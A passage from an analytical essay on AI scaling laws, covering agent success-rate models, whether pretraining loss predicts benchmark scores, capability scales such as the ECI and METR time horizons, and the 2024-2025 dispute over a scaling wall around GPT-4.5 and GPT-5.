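T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also implies that agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their half-life. An agent can handle tasks about a third as long as its half-life with 80% success, a seventh as long with 90%, and a seventieth as long with 99%. If half-lives double every seven months, agents reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, while Ord's model predicts a third. Ord took the rough fit as a sign that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor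 at recovering from mistakes.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the more flexible curve

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life model, this curve predicts more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones. It also makes forecasts of high reliability much less certain. Hamilton's curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well but differ 20-fold on the length of task an agent can complete with 99% success.

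The falling failure rate may itself be a result of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Average success drops from 100% to 75% over the first 10 minutes of task length, but only from 47% to 44% between 100 and 200 minutes, because at those lengths the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

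Zhao also tested an assumption behind any such reading of the curve, that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. He gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. In his first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Three more experiments, one of them on a model from another developer, showed the same effect. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of it. A success rate measured on short tasks is therefore likely to overstate how far a model will get on long ones, even if the steps are identical.

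### The last fractions of loss

Branwen's argument is about the errors that remain when the loss is already low. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after GPT-3's release in 2020, he follows a model through training and measures its loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, the model's sentences have begun to make sense.

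From there on, important improvements hardly lower the average loss. Branwen compares a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things with one that says "he". Any reader would notice the mistake, but a model that always gets the pronoun right has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses, or roughly 0.05 nats per token. Remembering over ten sentences whether a character is alive or dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because the model has already learned the easy patterns and the rest require common sense, logic and an understanding of other people's motives. He compares this to human life, where one bad decision among millions can send a person to prison.

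A tiny fall in average loss could accompany a large improvement in reasoning. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decisive step in an argument, and a model's probability of getting each such step right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Average loss falls by only 0.006 nats per token, but on a problem with ten decisive steps, the chance of getting them all right rises from 0.1% to 35%.

The same fall in loss could also be worth almost nothing, if the model got it by raising the probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 0.6%, perhaps because it had learned the house style of a few more websites. The remaining loss comes from obscure facts, typing errors and authors' habits as well as hard reasoning. Solving hard problems lowers the loss only slightly, but a small fall need not come from solving them. Branwen himself raised a similar doubt, that a model might keep absorbing surface facts without ever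 learning to reason, but he thought GPT-3 had largely dispelled it.

His comparison with people is weaker. He took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that matched it would have to understand everything a person does. But people are probably much worse than language models at guessing the next token, since they have little practice at it and no need to estimate exact probabilities. A model can therefore predict text better than people while still being worse than them at the tasks the text describes.

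One test of the argument is to measure loss only on the tokens that should matter. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work by Fang and others, who identified the roughly 9% of tokens that are much easier to predict with distant context. Perplexity on those tokens had a −0.96 correlation with task performance, while perplexity on the rest had almost none. This supports Branwen's view that a few tokens account for most of the value, at least for tasks that depend on long texts. It also means that two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in ability, depending on which tokens they predict well.

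## Does loss predict benchmark scores?

Forecasters of a plateau and forecasters of steady progress both treat the loss curve as evidence about ability. A third group thinks the curve predicts little besides loss. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. In their view, users care mainly about new abilities, and no comparable law describes when those appear. New abilities could therefore stop appearing even if the loss kept falling as predicted.

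Sara Hooker, also a computer scientist, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Many abilities improve irregularly with scale, and researchers often fit their curves to too few models. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her calling results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent". Hooker (2024) had already asked whether bigger is always better, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

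Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They don't show whether loss predicts benchmark scores, because a small model trained on more or better text may also have lower loss. To test that, several groups have measured both loss and scores on the same models.

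### Sudden jumps in ability

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which reported that on some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. The small models' scores therefore did not predict how larger ones would do. But on six such tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the loss on the correct answers was already falling with size among small models whose scores had not improved.

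*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a jump.

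They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. All-or-nothing scoring produced the familiar jump in performance. When the team scored the same outputs by how far they were from the correct string, performance improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring, but too rarely for a small test to detect. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss. The team also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

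These results explain how a smooth fall in loss can produce a jump in scores. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in the sense that the paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, since an answer to a sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong.

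Some jumps in performance remain even when the metric is continuous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers with different random seeds. The runs still fall into two clusters when each model is scored by its highest loss on any single token, a continuous measure. For such abilities, a forecaster can at best estimate the chance that a given run will succeed.

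### Equal loss, equal scores

The best evidence that loss predicts scores comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on varying amounts of data. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese training text.

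On all 12 benchmarks, models with equal loss got about equal scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the exams MMLU and C-Eval and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, and then scores began to rise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice on the two exams instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

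This contradicts the claim that loss predicts only loss, at least within one family of models. It is less useful for forecasting a new ability, because a developer whose model's loss had fallen from 2.6 to 2.3 would have seen no progress on MMLU and had no reason to expect any at 2.2. The figure also applies only to this text and this tokenizer, so nobody can use it to predict another developer's benchmark scores from its loss.

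*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds the same agreement across different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Some of its models made several passes over the same documents, while others trained on paraphrases. The paper measures loss in bits per byte, which makes tokenizers easier to compare. On each task, all the runs fall on a single curve relating loss to performance. But the largest model had only 600 million parameters.

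### The role of wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a major reason. A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a weaker model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, while a stronger model gives them 4% and 5%. The stronger model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it picks the wrong option.

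Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge, a school science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring only whether the model's top choice was right weakened the correlation further.

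The Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in the probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation. This limits the 2023 explanation that a continuous metric was enough to make progress predictable. But these correlations are for single questions, and averaging over hundreds of questions removes some of the noise.

### How often forecasts succeed

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18, or 39%, the score closely followed a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, it worsened with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. The 39% understates how often lower loss brings better scores, because those 28 include tasks on which models suddenly improved.

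The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on program code. Small changes to the test also had large effects. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which offered more answer choices.

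Other teams have predicted scores successfully. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with about 1% of the compute used for their 7- and 13-billion-parameter targets. They first predicted each target's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a score. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predicted scores for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight was about 4 points.

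The test format contributed to this success. Bhagia and colleagues had the models rate the text of each option separately, and even small models improve steadily on this task. The ability to answer by choosing a letter from a list appears only in models with several billion parameters, so the small models would have shown no trend to extrapolate in that format. Bhagia and colleagues also relied mainly on the loss on the benchmark's own answers, a figure developers rarely publish, though the loss on general web text worked better for three of the benchmarks.

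Krajewski and others at Apple got better results by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α differ by benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks and models with up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for methods that first predicted the loss. Krajewski and colleagues explain the difference by compounding, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

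Predicting scores directly from model size and data, without using loss, does not always help. When Bhagia and colleagues tried it, their average errors exceeded 30 points. The direct method also depends on the training text. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 did no better than chance at mathematics and code at any amount of compute tested.

The best-known success with a frontier model is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a programming test. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

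These experiments show that scores can sometimes be predicted from the resources used in training. They also support the view that each forecast holds only for a particular benchmark, training recipe and range of compute. Most of the experiments tested models straight after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

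### Why a capped score flattens

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score can mislead someone who wants to forecast ability, because no score can exceed 100%. Suppose a model's ability, x, rises by the same amount every year, and its score is

S = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Solving for x gives ln(S/(1 − S)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, known as the log-odds. The slope of the curve is

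dS/dx = S(1 − S)

At a score of 50%, the slope is 25 percentage points per unit of ability. At 95%, it is less than 5.

| Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 62% |

Ability rises by one unit in every row, but the gain in points shrinks to about an eighth of its first value. The cap on scores is enough to cause this flattening, which is called saturation. On a test that is still too hard, the same steady rise looks like acceleration. As log-odds rise from −4 to 0 in steps of one, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

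On real tests, guessing gives 25% when each question has four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. A score can therefore level off near the top either because of this ceiling or because ability has stopped rising, and only a harder test can show which.

### The MMLU-Pro plateau

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, by Hemant Shukla, infers a limit to scaling from scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It draws an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. It concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone is no longer the path to artificial general intelligence.

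The curve levels off because Shukla chose a function that levels off. He tried other families of curves and took their agreement at high compute as support, but the ones he names, such as the Gompertz curve, also approach a ceiling. His inputs have problems too. He uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.155. He also puts the training compute of Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule C ≈ 6ND comes to about 6 × 10^24.

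The figure of 1 to 2 points also conflicts with the same essay's other figures, which are about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 operations, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. The frontier models in his chart are close to 10^25.

Converting the scores to log-odds removes the apparent slowdown between the essay's two main milestones. Shukla's curve reaches 90% at 10^25 operations and 95% at 5.6 × 10^25, so the log-odds rise from 2.20 to 2.94 over three quarters of an order of magnitude, or 1.0 per tenfold increase. This is the same steady rise as in the table above, where each step near the top removes about 60% of the remaining errors. But both milestones come from the fitted curve, not from measurements, so they aren't evidence of steady progress. MMLU-Pro scores in this range cannot show which of the two forecasts is right.

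### Scales without a ceiling

One way around saturation is to combine easy and hard tests on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model m scores on benchmark b

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the previous derivation, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both.

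The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a unit, so Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The method uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force this trend to be straight.

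Ho and colleagues extended the trend and projected a further gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028, roughly three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They warn that progress could be slower because the projection doesn't account for what drives the trend. Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by applying the same method to newer data and rescaling the scores.

The ECI has weaknesses of its own. It reduces ability to one number, although developers specialise. On a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted on one that involves images. Many scores come from outside sources that tested models under different conditions. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them. Equal steps on the scale mean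 equal gains in ability only if the assumed S-shape is right.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, uses almost the same formula. METR fits

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets the steepness. The logarithm of human working time replaces the estimated difficulty, which gives the scale a concrete meaning. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 0.62. Their fitted relationship is

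h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The typical yearly gain of 0.55 units of capability therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that improves at exactly this rate. The first model has a one-hour horizon and scores 50% on a benchmark where each 0.55-unit gain in capability raises the log-odds of the score by one.

| Years | Capability gained | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
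|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 0.55 | 73% | 8 hours |
| 2 | 1.10 | 88% | 58 hours |
| 3 | 1.65 | 95% | 440 hours |

Forecasters looking at the same models will expect a plateau if they extend the benchmark column, steady progress if they extend the capability column, and explosive growth if they extend the horizon column.

A time horizon can be any length, but every set of tasks has a longest one. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. A model with a long horizon on METR's software-heavy tasks also may not have a long one on other work. Human completion times are another source of error, because people work at different speeds and long tasks are expensive to time.

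### Testing what loss adds

A forecaster usually knows other facts about a model besides its loss, such as its training compute or the scores of earlier versions. Loss is useful in practice only if adding it to these facts makes score predictions more accurate.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on small open models. They trained a neural network on 9,504 records of how scores change during training, from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. Scores kept rising on some tasks, levelled off on others, and fell on others. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve from loss to score had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true later loss.

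A version of the network given only past scores achieved about 90% of that improvement. The remaining 10% came from adding the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens. Adding average loss to past scores gave no improvement. This suggests that averaging discards the useful part of the information. Similarly, in work cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, a few key tokens accounted for most of the link between perplexity and performance.

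The experiment favours past scores because it tests predictions of how a run will continue when its early results are known. Loss could be more useful for predicting the scores of a new model that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to this one, ranking 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with actual performance, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

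Patel and colleagues did much better with statistics on how each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions, such as how often its top guess was right and how uncertain it was. A weighted combination of these reached 0.81 on benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the weights. But they measured the loss of the finished models rather than the base models. Post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text while making it better at solving problems, so their comparison is a harsh test of pretraining loss.

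To test this directly at the frontier, developers would measure each base model's loss on the same hidden text, in bits per byte, and publish it with the training compute before releasing any benchmark results. Forecasters would then predict each finished model's ECI score and time horizon twice, once from compute and earlier models' scores, and once with the loss added. The sample would have to include models whose loss is unusually high or low for their compute. Otherwise, loss and compute would carry nearly the same information, and adding loss would barely change the predictions even if it were a good predictor.

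Narayanan, Kapoor and Hooker would be wrong about the loss's value as a predictor if adding it consistently reduced the errors for developers whose models weren't used to fit the formula. If adding it made no difference across a few dozen models, forecasters would do better to extrapolate ability directly than to use the loss curve, which engineers would still use to plan training runs.

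## The dispute over a scaling wall, 2024 to 2025

Between November 2024 and August 2025, journalists, critics and developers argued over whether scaling had stopped working. They relied on benchmark scores, release dates and anonymous remarks because no developer had published the loss of its newest models.

### The reports of November 2024

The Information started the dispute with a report that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. According to *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* in The Decoder, The Information's sources said that Orion, OpenAI's next model, had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, and was not consistently better than GPT-4 at programming.

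Days later Bloomberg reported similar trouble at three companies, in an article NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. OpenAI's Orion had not performed as well as the company wanted, and Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on evaluations than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

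Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and championed scaling there, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. In December he gave a reason: compute keeps growing, but "we have but one internet", so pretraining as people know it will end (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*).

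In *CONFIRMED*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the news about Orion as proof of his 2022 argument that deep learning was hitting a wall. Altman posted his answer on 14 November, "there is no wall" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws (Booth, 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful, calling the laws "empirical regularities" and saying he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

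Booth points out that the speakers had interests at stake. Amodei's company depended on building more powerful models. Sutskever's new company had less money and compute than its rivals, so it stood to gain if scale mattered less.

### How large a step to expect

The reports compared Orion with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that was the wrong comparison if Orion was a smaller increase in compute. OpenAI staff later said, in a talk quoted by the supercomputing writer Lockwood, that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about a hundredfold increase in compute. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, was a tenfold increase, which is half as large on a logarithmic scale.

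The table puts all three models on the compute form of the Chinchilla curve, using compute estimates from tmychow's 2025 Substack essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss (nats) | Fall from the previous model | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.246 | | |
| GPT-4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 50% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.087 | 0.037 | 30% |

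These are predictions from the formula, and the real models used different data and methods. But by the formula, even a run that went perfectly would have lowered the loss by less than a third as much as the previous step did. Anyone who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4's would have been disappointed even if the scaling law held exactly.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for a model that could already write a PhD thesis. A model that "missed internal expectations" may therefore have performed worse than a fitted curve predicted, or only worse than staff had hoped, and the reports didn't make clear which.

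### Three explanations for a disappointing model

At least three things could have gone wrong: the loss fell less than the fitted curve predicted, the loss fell as predicted but users noticed little improvement, or a training run failed for engineering reasons. Gwern Branwen complained at the time that the rumours were too vague to tell these cases apart.

There was almost no public evidence that loss was higher than the scaling laws predicted. None of the reports gave a loss figure, and the complaints about Claude 3.5 Opus concerned its evaluation results. The closest thing to evidence was in Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, where the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the curves were starting to bend slightly, although he had heard nothing from inside the laboratories to suggest that the scaling laws were stopping. But total loss bends toward its floor on logarithmic axes even when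 the law holds, so a slight bend doesn't prove that a model did worse than predicted.

Lambert thought that scaling was working technically but that users, especially average ones, were seeing slower improvement. Chat models already handled most ordinary requests, and he found it hard to get excited about a model that did the same things more reliably. In December, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark conceded in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that larger models were gaining less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had. If Anthropic was also right that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, then loss was still falling as predicted, but those reductions were producing smaller gains on the benchmarks.

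AI labs also had engineering problems. Hu and Tong reported hardware failures and power shortages, and noted that researchers might not learn how good a model was until the end of a training run lasting months.

Bloomberg's sources partly blamed Orion's weak programming on a shortage of code to train on, which doesn't quite fit any of these explanations. The Chinchilla formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a general data shortage. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses that the model had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data. Starting from GPT-4's reported size (280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens), those increases remove 28% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% if parameters and data grow equally. With no new data at all, the figure is 23%. A shortage of general text would therefore have made the loss only slightly worse, but a shortage of code could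 still have hurt programming badly.

### Forecasts without dates

The public statements sounded like forecasts, but they were hard to test.

| Person | Forecast | Date | Measure | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Pretraining in its current form will end | None | None | Pretraining needs a growing supply of internet text |
| Marcus | Larger language models will bring little more, and the investment bubble may burst | None | Benchmark gains between releases | Smaller gains per release mean the method is nearly exhausted |
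| Altman | Progress will not hit a wall | None | None | New chips and methods will make up for any weakness in pretraining |
| Amodei | Scaling will probably continue | None | None | Developers will find ways around shortages such as that of data |

Marcus came closest to a testable claim in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024). He plotted scores on the MMLU exam and found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but little change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that a score near 100% has little room to rise, so he also looked at Connections, a *New York Times* word game that bright people usually solve and that models then played badly. GPT-4 Turbo was only modestly better than GPT-4 at that too.

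Avoiding the ceiling was a good idea, but GPT-4 Turbo was a poor test of scaling. OpenAI charged a third as much for its input text as for GPT-4's, and tmychow says that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. Both points count against Marcus's suspicion that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed GPT-5. He showed that scores rose little between two releases at most 13 months apart, which does not establish what a larger model would have scored.

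### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, on 27 February 2025. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, according to two former employees, the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but it never improved enough across the board to justify the name. OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line within hours.

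OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its predecessor in ChatGPT, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Share of GPT-4o's errors that GPT-4.5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
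| MMMLU (many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 19% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but the much cheaper o3-mini beat it by a wide margin in mathematics. Kahn puts GPT-4.5's price at 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's. Human testers showed a modest preference for its answers over GPT-4o's, choosing them for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type.

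Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". Lambert admitted that he had expected the benefits of this round of scaling to be obvious, and they weren't. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company was seeing "the same returns" as before and that GPT-4.5 matched projections from earlier models. He gave no figures and didn't say whether the projections were of loss or something else.

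In OpenAI's April talk, one speaker said that test loss could be predicted and that lower loss brought greater intelligence in "intangible" ways. On this account, the model's loss had fallen as planned, but the benefits were hard to measure. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the talk, also mentions engineering problems, including high failure rates early in the run and a rare bug in PyTorch, the software library used for training, that had caused several seemingly unrelated faults. Fixing problems during the run improved performance, which makes it less likely that faults ruined the final model, though only OpenAI could check.

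The best outside test came from an essay by tmychow, which used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. Meta built them with similar methods, and they ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences between them mostly reflected compute. The essay fitted benchmark scores to compute and extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

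This is decent evidence against a collapse in the returns to pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the loss law held, because it relies on scores instead of loss and on a guess for GPT-4.5's compute. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that post-training had improved between model generations. Better post-training could have raised GPT-4.5's scores enough to hide a disappointing base model, and outsiders could not check because they had no access to it.

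### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

By the time GPT-4.5 appeared, developers had found that they could improve their models more cheaply by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning and letting them use more compute on each question. Hu and Tong quote OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, so this result is weak evidence of the gain from longer reasoning on other tasks.

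In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was too early to declare the end of model scaling. They saw the industry's sudden change of mind as a reason to trust insiders' forecasts less. They expected longer reasoning to bring rapid but uneven gains, with larger gains where answers are easy to check. The scores in OpenAI's table fit that view. The reasoning model o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on competition mathematics but far lower on one of the two programming tests, although its small size may partly explain the lower score.

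When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. The company had increased reinforcement learning compute by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains (OpenAI, 2025).

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 to a mixed reception. According to the blog Daily Planet, Marcus listed its release among the events that had turned experts against the idea that language models would soon reach human-level general intelligence. But GPT-5 probably didn't use a larger pretraining run, so its performance could not settle whether such runs still produced better models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million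 of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and data to use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used them on a smaller one.

On the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was a larger advance than its reception suggested. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4 after almost two years, and GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 less than six months later. Many people compared GPT-5 with the o-series models released just before it, which had already delivered much of that gain.

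### How the forecasts turned out

Marcus was right that making models larger would not by itself produce another leap like GPT-4 in 2024 or 2025, but he was wrong about progress as a whole. In November 2024 he told Booth that "it seems like we are stuck". Yet by May 2026 models had nearly saturated GPQA, a science test on which the best score had been about 60% in mid-2024. He can't defend his broader claim by saying that he only criticised pure scaling, which he defined as adding data and compute without fundamental changes in architecture, because reasoning models kept the same basic architecture and gained much of their ability from additional compute.

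His warning about hallucinations, or invented facts, was more accurate. GPT-4.5 still gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, down from 62% for GPT-4o. His financial forecast has not come true so far. He wrote that the bubble might burst quickly once investors saw the problem, but two years later the large cloud companies were still raising their spending on data centres.

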